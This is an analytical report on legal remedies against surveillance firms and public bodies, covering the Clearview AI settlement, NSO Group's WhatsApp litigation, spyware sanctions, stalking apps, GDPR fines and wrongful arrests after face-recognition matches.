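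Weissman and Claypool's more basic objection was that victims would receive more the better Clearview did, so their compensation would depend on the surveillance they had sued to stop. They quoted a law review article by Margaret Schaack criticising such deals for "transforming victims into shareholders". The court called these objections thoughtful but said their weight depended on privacy claims that no court had tested. It was also intrigued by Schaack's suggestion that class members with moral qualms could sell their shares to other members.

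The victims' 23% stake in Clearview also does little to deter. The company's value comes almost entirely from scraped photographs, and a founder who knew the penalty in advance would still keep 77% of that value and have a reason to start the company. The stake may still be the best available way to compensate victims, since it gives them a share of future income that the company does not yet have.

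Bankrupting Clearview would not necessarily have protected anyone's privacy. The database would have been its main asset, and a bankruptcy court could have let the company sell it to pay its debts. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data went to a new owner.

The case is back with the district court, and the parties are free to negotiate a quite different settlement. Any new settlement needs separate representatives for people outside the favoured states. If it resembles the old one, the judge must also examine Clearview's revenue to value the cash option.

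### Crimes solved

Clearview's main defence, apart from jurisdiction, is that its product catches criminals. The district judge accepted that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people, but worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity. The Seventh Circuit said politicians should weigh these effects. The technology also has support in Germany. The Library of Congress reports that the governing parties there proposed letting the federal police search such databases after journalists used a similar tool to trace a German terrorist whom the police had sought for decades.

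If the benefits are as large as Clearview says, a legislature could authorise the database and limit who may search it and for which crimes. The benefits do not justify letting a private company decide this for itself. They also do not justify Clearview's sales before 2022 to private buyers, who searched for shoplifters and customers as well as dangerous criminals.

### What Clearview changed and what it kept

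The biggest change is in who Clearview sells to. It pledged to offer subscriptions only to government agencies, and it left Canada in 2020 and the United Kingdom after the trial. When a new state privacy law has made it necessary, Clearview has either extended its Illinois opt-out to that state, as in California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. New York residents still had no opt-out in July 2026, though the state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill the month before.

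An opt-out protects only people who know about Clearview and take the trouble to opt out. The company tried to exclude Illinois more broadly by rejecting photographs whose location data, web address or server pointed to the state. But it estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data, so a picture of someone in Chicago on an ordinary social media page would usually not have been rejected.

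Legal costs have also hurt the company. Biometric Update reported that legal defence, marketing and lobbying had consumed much of its revenue growth. But the growth in the database shows no sign of the fines:

| Date | Images in the database | Main penalties and rulings since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Over 20 billion | Fines in Italy, the UK, Greece and France; ACLU settlement |
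| June 2024 | 50 billion | Second French penalty; UK tribunal cancels fine |
| October 2025 | Over 60 billion | Dutch fine; UK tribunal ruling reversed |
| 2026 | Over 70 billion | US class settlement thrown out |

The last two figures are Clearview's own claims, reported by noyb and Biometric Update, and the company has an interest in exaggerating. But even the 2022 and 2024 figures imply that it added about 50 million images a day while European authorities were ordering it to stop.

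Federal contracts have grown as well. In September 2025 the US immigration agency ICE signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million over as many as four years. That maximum is more than half of Clearview's 2024 revenue. The border agency followed in February 2026 with a one-year contract for $225,000, according to BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security*. Army special forces and the Bureau of Indian Affairs also use the service. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the bureau wanted six accounts to look for missing people. Clearview's growth has been in sales to federal agencies, which the ACLU settlement does not restrict.

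Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that in September 2026 Clearview was also testing a tool that starts from a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. The tool could make the same photographs worth more to Clearview's clients. It could also make a wrong match more harmful, because the software would build a file on the wrong person.

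## Have lawsuits constrained the makers of spyware?

Lawsuits have constrained one spyware maker, NSO Group, largely because WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could afford to litigate for seven years. NSO owes $4.4 million in damages and a court has banned it from WhatsApp, but in October 2026 the judge refused to hold it in contempt for allegedly breaking the ban. Individual victims have won nothing from NSO in American courts. The US blacklist seems to have cost NSO more than the damages did, although governments can buy similar tools from other firms.

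### The attack on WhatsApp

NSO's main product, Pegasus, lets a government client read a phone's messages, follow its location and switch on its microphone and camera. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) describes how NSO called the targets from WhatsApp accounts it had set up. Each call carried the malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to the phone, and the owner did not have to do anything.

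WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for. The trial judge rejected this argument in July 2020, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected it in November 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, more than three and a half years after the attack on WhatsApp users.

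### Why the judge found NSO liable

In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against NSO without a trial on liability in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*. She relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which also covers people who have permission to use a computer but go beyond it. Anyone with an account may send messages through WhatsApp's servers, so NSO had some permission to use them. But NSO's modified version of the app also used the servers to find out details of the target's phone, such as the structure of its operating system, which an ordinary user cannot do.

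The judge concluded from NSO's redesign of Pegasus after WhatsApp fixed the first flaw that the company had acted intentionally. NSO argued that its clients operated the software, but the statute covers conspirators as well. The judge also found that NSO had broken California's equivalent law and WhatsApp's terms of service.

NSO's secrecy hurt its defence. The judge had ordered it to hand over code showing everything Pegasus does. NSO cited Israeli restrictions and offered only the code from one server, which only Israeli citizens could inspect, in Israel. As a sanction, the judge treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California, which supported her finding that a Californian court had jurisdiction over the Israeli company.

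### From $167 million to $4 million

In May 2025 a US jury ordered NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. The punitive damages were about 376 times the compensation, which was the full amount WhatsApp had requested.

In October 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California cut the punitive damages against NSO Group to $4,002,471 (*WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, 2025). The US Constitution forbids grossly excessive punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit limits them in proportion to the compensation. If the economic loss is significant, punitive damages can be up to four times the compensation for conduct that is not particularly egregious, and up to nine times for worse conduct. Higher ratios require both an insignificant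 loss and "particularly egregious" conduct.

The judge thought there had been too few smartphone surveillance cases for her to put NSO in the worst category, though she said later courts might. She still awarded the most she could, punitive damages of nine times the compensatory damages, because the intrusions were repeated, deliberate and covert.

The cap ties NSO's punitive damages to the compensation, which covered only a small part of the harm. It covered WhatsApp's own costs but not what happened to the people whose phones NSO's clients searched. The judge had also kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury. Together, the compensation and punitive damages come to $4.4 million, or about $3,200 per phone.

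The sum also looks small next to NSO's revenue from the attacks, which WhatsApp's lawyers told the court was at least $31 million in 2019. At a 10% discount rate, $4.4 million paid in October 2025 was worth about $2.4 million at the time of the attack. If damages were the only consequence, the breach was probably still profitable after NSO's running costs. On the same basis, the jury's award would have been worth about $95 million, which is more than NSO gained.

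After the cut, WhatsApp's total award is ten times its proven loss. By Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier, that would be right if one attack in ten led to payment. The real share is probably lower, because the software is designed to leave no trace.

But NSO could have paid only a small part of the jury's $167 million award. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified at the trial that the company had lost $12 million in 2024 and had about $5 million in the bank, which is close to the reduced award. The reduction therefore probably cost WhatsApp much less than the difference between the two awards, unless NSO's owners would have put in more money to save the company.

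### A ban from WhatsApp

The judge issued a permanent injunction along with the cut. To do so, she had to find that WhatsApp faced harm that money could not repair, that the balance of hardship favoured WhatsApp, and that the order would not damage the public interest.

She reasoned that WhatsApp sells privacy, so anyone who breaks its encryption damages its product. She thought money would not be enough because NSO still had its tools and WhatsApp would have to sue again after every new attack. NSO's head of research had supported this argument by answering "this is our business" when asked whether the company still put effort into getting round WhatsApp's security.

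NSO argued that an injunction would harm the public because police use Pegasus against terrorists and criminals. The judge found no evidence of such use in the United States. NSO's expert, a former prosecutor, admitted that he knew of Pegasus's successes only from public reports such as newspaper articles.

The injunction bars NSO from developing or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, creating WhatsApp accounts, or reverse engineering the app. NSO must also delete the code and data it took. However, the order covers only WhatsApp, because the judge had no evidence about Meta's other services, and exempts the governments that buy from NSO.

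NSO had told the court that the injunction would "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk" and "force NSO out of business". After the ruling, its spokesperson welcomed the exemption and said customers would continue using the technology, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The contrast suggests the warning was at least partly a legal tactic. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware, thought the ban "seriously dims" the value of NSO's product, since a government would pay less for spyware that cannot get in through the world's most popular messaging app.

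NSO appealed in November 2025 and asked the judge to suspend the injunction, claiming that the harm to its business would be "catastrophic", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge refused in December because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win.

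The appeal covers liability, damages and the injunction, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting WhatsApp in May 2026. So did Access Now (2026), a digital rights group, with ten other organisations. They argue that journalists and activists need secure messaging, and that NSO threatens American national security. The two sides were still filing written arguments in June 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

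### WhatsApp's failed attempt to enforce the ban

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had found 23 new accounts linked to NSO and malicious links sent to users. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator. He said the accounts showed technical and behavioural patterns that Meta had previously associated with NSO's testing, but he did not say what the patterns were. WhatsApp feared that the details would help spyware makers avoid detection.

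On 16 October the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and she could not check a claim whose basis WhatsApp kept secret. She said that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. As Rijo points out, she found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation of the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it.

The ruling makes the injunction a much weaker deterrent, because NSO has less to fear if WhatsApp must reveal its own methods to prove a violation. Apple had already dropped its own case against NSO in September 2024, partly to protect its security information. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now warned that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry.

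Still, a court cannot punish a company on its opponent's word alone, and NSO has a right to dispute the evidence. An order that let only the judge, outside lawyers and independent experts see the details might protect that right while limiting the risk of a leak. WhatsApp would have to accept the remaining risk, and NSO's lawyers would have to respond without telling their client everything.

### The victims' cases in American courts

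Three lawsuits by people who say NSO's clients hacked them have failed or stalled in the United States:

| Claimants | Sued | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Francesco Corallo, a casino owner in the Caribbean | September 2022 | Dismissed in September 2024 |
| Carlos Dada and other staff of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro | November 2022 | Dismissed in March 2024, revived in July 2025, dismissed again in September 2026 |
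| Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi | June 2023 | Dismissed in October 2023, appeal lost in May 2025 |

None of these courts decided whether the spying was unlawful. Berger (2026) explains the two obstacles in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*. An American court has no power over a foreign company unless the company aimed its conduct at the state where the court sits. Even with that power, the court can decline the case when another country's courts are better placed to hear it.

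Corallo argued that hacking his iPhone meant hacking Apple's servers in California. The judge called this speculative and noted that Corallo was a foreigner suing foreigners over acts abroad. Khashoggi's widow said she had lived in Virginia, but the appeal court found that she had not described clearly enough when she lived there, or shown that NSO itself, rather than the Saudi or Emirati authorities, had targeted her. NSO also claimed immunity in her case but lost on that point.

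Journalists at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro sued NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus spyware. Pegasus infected their phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, often when they were about to publish major stories. They are asking the court to order NSO to name the client behind the attacks and to return and delete their data. A district judge dismissed the case as "entirely foreign", but the Ninth Circuit revived it because he had given too little weight to the fact that some plaintiffs lived in the United States, including one American citizen.

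On 30 September 2026 the district court dismissed the Salvadoran journalists' lawsuit against NSO again, this time because it lacked jurisdiction over the company. The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in California (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). They are appealing (Knight Institute, *Dada v. NSO Group*). Almost four years after they sued, no court has considered the merits of their claims.

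WhatsApp avoided these obstacles because it is an American company based in California and owns the servers. Villegas Bravo expected WhatsApp's victory to help the victims, since NSO could no longer claim that defending itself in California was impractical. The second El Faro dismissal suggests that the help is limited, because a court can be a convenient place for a trial and still lack power over the defendant.

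American judges have repeatedly pointed to Israel as the better place to sue. Berger searched for such cases there and found only four against NSO. Israeli courts usually hear them in private and forbid publication on national security grounds, so he often could not find out how they ended. In one public ruling, a judge rejected Amnesty International's petition to revoke NSO's export licence because Amnesty had not proved an attempt to hack one of its activists, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Court Dismisses Amnesty's Petition Against Spyware Firm NSO*.

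Berger concludes that big technology companies are better placed than victims to act as regulators of spyware, because they have the money, the evidence and a claim that American courts will hear. He also warns that NSO is an unusually easy target, because suing such a notorious firm brings good publicity and suing an obscure one would not. Technology companies also choose their cases to suit their own interests, as Apple's withdrawal shows, and any damages go to them instead of the people under surveillance.

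### Suing the government that used the spyware

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, sued Saudi Arabia instead of NSO after Pegasus infected his phones in 2018. In 2022 the High Court rejected Saudi Arabia's claim to immunity because British law makes an exception for personal injury caused by acts in the UK. The judge accepted that psychiatric harm counts as personal injury. Saudi Arabia lost its right to appeal when it did not provide security for legal costs.

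In January 2026 the court ordered it to pay him about £3 million, largely for the earnings he lost when depression ended his career. Berger cites the case as an example of the legal attention that spying by autocratic governments now attracts. The award is more than a thousand times the €3,000 that a European court might give for online tracking. It is also close to what WhatsApp won for 1,400 phones, which shows how much harm that compensation left out.

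The award may be hard to collect, since British law protects state property from seizure unless the state uses it for commercial purposes. NSO owes the claimant nothing, so the case could deter spyware makers only indirectly, if governments became less willing to buy Pegasus for use against people in Britain.

### Spain and Poland

Spain's National Court investigated who had used Pegasus against the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and several of his ministers. The judge, José Luis Calama, closed the case in July 2023, reopened it when France sent evidence about attacks on its own politicians, and closed it again in January 2026. According to Palestina Komitee's *Spanish court points finger at Israel as it drops Pegasus spyware case*, Israel repeatedly failed to answer his requests, including one to question NSO's chief executive. An ordinary victim's chances are poor if even a prime minister's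 case fails for lack of evidence. In a separate case about a Catalan lawyer, a Barcelona court ruled in 2025 that prosecutors could pursue three former NSO executives.

In Poland, the evidence is inside the country, and the cases concern the officials who bought and used Pegasus. The previous government paid for it in 2017 with 25 million zloty (about €6 million) from a fund meant for crime victims. After a change of government, the prosecutor general told parliament in 2024 that Polish agencies had used it against nearly 600 people. Prosecutors are pursuing former officials, but one of the most senior, the former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, received asylum in Hungary in January 2026. Even if officials are convicted, NSO, which makes Pegasus, would lose nothing more than a contract.

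### Greece fines and then convicts

Greece is the only EU country to have convicted the people behind a spyware company. Intellexa, a group of companies founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells Predator, a rival to Pegasus. In 2022 it emerged that someone had infected the journalist Thanasis Koukakis's phone with Predator and had tried to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party. The head of the intelligence service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned.

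The Greek data protection authority fined Intellexa €50,000 in January 2023 for failing to cooperate with its investigation, not for the spying itself. A leaked Intellexa offer from 2022 priced one spyware package at €8 million, 160 times the fine. For a company in this business, obstructing the authority was cheaper than helping it. The authority did trace the text messages used to deliver Predator and identified 87 targets.

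In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three business associates of violating the secrecy of communications and illegally accessing personal data. They face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences while they appeal. The charges were only misdemeanours, and in 2024 a prosecutor had cleared the Greek state agencies of involvement. Even so, a prison sentence is a more serious threat to the managers than a €50,000 fine.

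### Stalking apps

Consumer stalking apps copy messages, locations and photographs from a phone, usually after a jealous partner has secretly installed them. Most sellers are small businesses. American authorities have relied more on bans than on financial penalties, partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

The FTC brought its first such case in 2019, against Retina-X. In 2021 it went further, banning the maker of SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business and ordering them to delete the data they had collected. The news site TechCrunch linked Zuckerman's company to another spying app, SpyTrac, in 2022. In 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift the ban, and it refused that December. His request suggests that the ban was a burden, but the link to SpyTrac shows that it is hard to enforce.

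New York's attorney general obtained $410,000 in 2023 from Patrick Hinchy, whose 16 companies promoted stalking apps, and required him to change the apps to alert the phone's owner. Criminal cases are rare. The maker of StealthGenie paid a $500,000 fine in 2014, and the next successful federal prosecution of a stalking-app maker came in January 2026, when Bryan Fleming of pcTattletale pleaded guilty. His app had already closed in 2024 after a hacker broke into it. Hackers have also forced other stalking apps to shut down, and may have closed as many as legal action has.

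### Blacklists and sanctions

Governments can act against spyware makers much faster than courts can. In July 2021 a group of news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. That November the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which Berger describes as effectively barring business with American companies. The WhatsApp jury reached its verdict three and a half years after the listing.

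The scandal and the blacklist seem to have caused most of NSO's financial decline. In 2019 its founders bought it back at a valuation of about $1 billion. Investors withdrew after 2021, and the company lost money for years. In 2023 lenders gave up control after a restructuring of roughly $500 million in debt, and the co-founder Omri Lavie took over, according to Calcalist's *Endgame for Pegasus?*. In October 2025 American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. NSO therefore lost nearly all of its value before the injunction, though the pending lawsuit must have worried buyers too.

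The blacklist did not put NSO out of business. Calcalist reports that NSO had returned to around break-even or a slight profit before the sale, though Shohat testified to a $12 million loss in 2024. NSO has since hired David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as its chairman, which the press described as a bid to get off the blacklist. A president can remove a company from the list, but NSO would have to persuade a court to lift the injunction.

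Israel also tightened its export controls. It had licensed Pegasus exports and used them in diplomacy, for instance in negotiations with the United Arab Emirates. After the Pegasus Project, the defence ministry announced that it had revoked thousands of export licences. If a spyware maker needs a licence for every sale, a willing home government can stop it more surely than any foreign court can.

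Sanctions on Intellexa were harsher on paper, but the group kept operating. In March 2024 the US Treasury froze any American assets of Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and several of the group's companies, and banned Americans from dealing with them. The security firm Recorded Future saw Predator's servers go quiet, then found new ones within months. In December 2025 Google's researchers reported that Intellexa was still developing new ways to break into phones. That month the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two others, two months before the Athens court convicted her.

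Little is public about Intellexa's revenue, so nobody can say how much the sanctions cost it. Its customers are governments, many of which can pay without using an American bank. Sanctions probably work better against investors, staff and suppliers, who have more to lose in the United States.

Other firms have benefited from NSO's decline. Paragon, an Israeli company that sells the spyware Graphite, shaped its business to suit American law and interests, according to Berger. An American investment firm bought it in December 2024 for a reported $500 million or more, many times what NSO sold for ten months later. In January 2025 WhatsApp said Paragon's clients had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. ICE, the US immigration agency, has reportedly obtained Graphite, which makes the US unlikely to blacklist Paragon.

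## Do the remedies reach police and other public bodies?

Police in Europe rarely face privacy fines, and Americans who sue the police first have to overcome immunity defences. A few victims have won money, but usually too little to matter to a police force. Rules that a court can enforce have changed police practice more than payments have. Lawsuits have so far done little to restrain US immigration agents, who scan people's faces with a phone app.

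The state is a main buyer of AI-enabled surveillance, including Clearview's face search, but the deterrence condition applies poorly to public bodies. A police force makes no profit from scanning faces, so its gain, G, consists of arrests and political credit, and taxpayers fund any penalty. Suppliers sometimes claim that the state's protection covers them too, as Clearview does in Britain and NSO did in California.

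### The exemption from GDPR fines

Article 83(7) of the GDPR leaves each country to decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies, and up to what amount. Countries have chosen very differently:

| Country | Fines on public bodies |
|---|---|
| Germany, Austria | None |
| Belgium | None, unless the body sells goods or services on a market |
| France | None on the state itself |
| Poland | Up to 100,000 zloty (about €23,000) |
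| Sweden | Up to 10 million kronor (about €900,000) |
| Ireland | Up to €1 million, unless the body competes with private firms |

Ireland's €645,000 fine on its health service in August 2026 was therefore almost two thirds of the maximum. In September 2025 the EDPB reported Polish fines of €1,170 on a welfare centre and €2,341 on a mayor who had ignored the risk of a ransomware attack. In Belgium, an employee of the finance ministry looked up a woman's address and visited her at home. The regulator warned the ministry in February 2026 but did not fine it, according to a dataset of decisions on Hugging Face.

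The exemption covers only fines. Regulators can still order a public body to stop using data or to erase it, and people can still claim compensation, as they did from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU's AI Act, which restricts live face recognition by the police, also lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

A dispute over a school survey will clarify which bodies the exemption covers. In 2019 a Belgian school surveyed pupils online about their well-being without first telling their parents, and a father complained. The school belongs to a private non-profit association that receives public subsidies. The regulator fined the association €2,000 in 2020, then €1,000 after a court told it to reconsider. The association argued that its subsidised schools made it a public authority under Belgian law, so the regulator could not fine it. A Brussels court twice annulled the second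 fine, and Belgium's highest court asked the Court of Justice for guidance in case C-458/25.

On 10 September 2026 Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that Belgian law cannot shield the association from a fine, according to Rijo's *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (2026). In his view, a country may exempt its public authorities from fines but not a private organisation that does public work. His opinion does not bind the judges, but if they follow it, a private company that runs cameras for a city should not escape a fine merely because the city pays for them.

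### The police data directive

Ordinary police work falls outside the GDPR. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead covers personal data that police and prosecutors use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It lets them use biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place, and it gives people a right to compensation. But it takes effect through national laws, and it requires "dissuasive" penalties without setting amounts. Neither the GDPR nor the directive covers intelligence services' national security work.

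Sweden has shown that a country can fine its own police. In February 2021 its regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. It also told the police to make sure, as far as possible, that Clearview deleted the data they had sent it. The fine was roughly 0.01% of the police's annual budget, but the police could not ignore it the way Clearview could ignore fines against it.

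### Human rights rulings with little or no money

According to Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, the first successful challenge to police face recognition ended without any payment. South Wales Police had begun using cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments in Cardiff, one near Christmas shoppers in December 2017 and the other at a protest in March 2018.

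Bridges won on three of his five grounds in August 2020. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal declared that the scanning interfered with the right to private life without a proper legal basis, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had failed in its legal duty to consider equality. Bridges received no damages, and each side paid its own costs.

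The legal basis was inadequate mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. A force could fix that by writing better rules. The judges rejected Bridges's separate argument that the scanning was disproportionate, and South Wales Police later resumed scanning under new policies. The ruling gave the police clearer rules to follow, but face scanning has grown since. By 2024 British forces were scanning about 4.7 million faces a year. In November 2026 Merseyside Police were preparing to scan faces in Liverpool with government funding, and the Metropolitan Police had started a trial of phone-based face recognition with 100 officers, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

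The European Court of Human Rights can award compensation, but the sums are modest. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), it concluded that Moscow police had used face recognition to find a man who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. He was unlikely ever to receive the money, because Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in 2022.

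An older judgment had a much larger effect without any damages. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), two people complained that the police had kept their fingerprints and DNA although neither had been convicted. The court held that its finding in their favour was sufficient compensation and awarded them only costs. Parliament changed the law in 2012, and the authorities then destroyed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of innocent people and children.

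### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Officials can plead qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless the right was clearly established when they acted, usually by an earlier case with similar facts. This defence helps the police most when a technology is new and few such cases exist. A city has no qualified immunity, but it pays only if its own policy or custom caused the violation.

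Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo lineup. The police held him for about 30 hours. His lawsuit, filed in April 2021, alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

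The city settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change how its police use the technology, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the main rules:

- The police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
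- They may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- They must audit every case since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

Police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

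The lineup rules matter most because the software searches for people who look like the suspect. A witness who then sees the best match alongside five strangers is likely to choose the match even if it is the wrong person, so the lineup adds little evidence.

Other cases are proceeding without a settlement. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a false face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead and refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Rulings like this make the right better established, so later detectives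 will find it harder to claim immunity. In Florida, the ACLU is pursuing a case over a 2023 match that led to an arrest eight months later (Waagmeester, *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*, 2026).

### Immigration agents' face-recognition app

Federal agents are harder to sue than local police because Section 1983 generally does not cover them. The Supreme Court allowed some damages claims against federal officers in 1971, but in 2022 it refused to allow one against a Border Patrol agent. People can sue the US government for wrongs such as false arrest, but they cannot get punitive damages. The Privacy Act of 1974 protects only citizens and permanent residents, and since a 2012 ruling they cannot get damages under it for distress alone. BIPA does not apply to public bodies.

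In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a phone camera. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A complaint quoted by Law&Crime alleges that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. According to an internal government document cited by the privacy group EPIC (2025), people cannot opt out and the government will keep the data for 15 years, even for US citizens.

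On 12 January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, over the face scans, roving patrols and warrantless arrests. They asked for an injunction and a declaration, but no damages (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*). Later that month, Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026) reported in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* that agents had scanned teenagers' faces outside a school in Aurora, Illinois.

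On 30 November the judge dismissed the case because the state and city had not shown standing, the right to sue. They had filed after many of the agents had left Illinois, which left only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct". *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026) notes that the state and city have until 1 February to try again, and that the judge said she did not condone what the agents had done. An agency that moves from city to city can therefore leave before a court can act.

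People who observe immigration raids have brought a class action in Maine, alleging that agents scanned their faces and number plates to identify them (Biometric Update, *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters*). Court records from the case show how ICE's files on a person can feed into border screening (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). In a separate case, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is seeking government records on the Mobile Fortify app because outsiders know little about how agents use it (*Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*).

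The tool may also spread to local police. ICE planned to give it to thousands of officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). By statute, local officers whom ICE deputises for immigration work count as federal officers in lawsuits over that work, so people they harm could lose the remedy that Williams used. Illinois has passed laws that let people sue immigration agents, but in August 2026 a judge allowed the federal government's challenge to those laws to continue (Bilyk, *Judge*, 2026).

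### Do rules change more than payments?

Detroit's police budget is roughly $400 million a year, so $300,000 equals less than seven hours of spending. The payment alone gave the force little reason to change. The rules, by contrast, forbid the steps that led to Williams's arrest. Similarly, *Marper* led to the destruction of 1.7 million records, though the two people who brought the case received no damages.

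But rules do not work by themselves. Detroit police told Michigan Public that after the Williams arrest, well before the settlement, they wrote a face-recognition policy requiring three independent sign-offs. They still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match in February 2023. In Kentucky, according to Osorio's complaint, the department already treated matches only as leads. Crow's Nest links to a report that ICE officers scan cars at random, in breach of their own department's privacy rules. By contrast, a court can punish Detroit for breaking its newer rules. It is harder to tell whether those rules have prevented false arrests, because Detroit has so few publicly known cases that several years without one could be chance.

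Courts also have less power to enforce their orders against an unwilling national government. Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data* reports that a California judge fined the federal government $500 a day for disobeying an order to copy the contents of agents' phones. The fine comes to $182,500 a year, while Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in extra funding in 2025.

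Claims for damages can also lead to new rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a man whom Los Angeles police had choked could not seek an injunction because he could not show that they would probably choke him again. He could still claim damages. Someone whom the police wrongly arrest once is in the same position, so the damages claim allows the case to continue until the city agrees to new rules. Illinois and Chicago did not seek damages, and their case ended when the judge found the future harm too speculative.

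### Does a fine only move taxpayers' money?

Critics of fines on public bodies say that the state is paying itself. The UK regulator partly accepts this and prefers to reprimand public bodies. In 2024 it fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its whole workforce, and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this approach. A large fine could have left the force with less money to protect the officers whose names it had exposed.

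The objection is much weaker against compensation, because the money goes to the person the police harmed. Taxpayers pay for it, but they also pay for other public mistakes, and without compensation Williams would have borne the loss alone.

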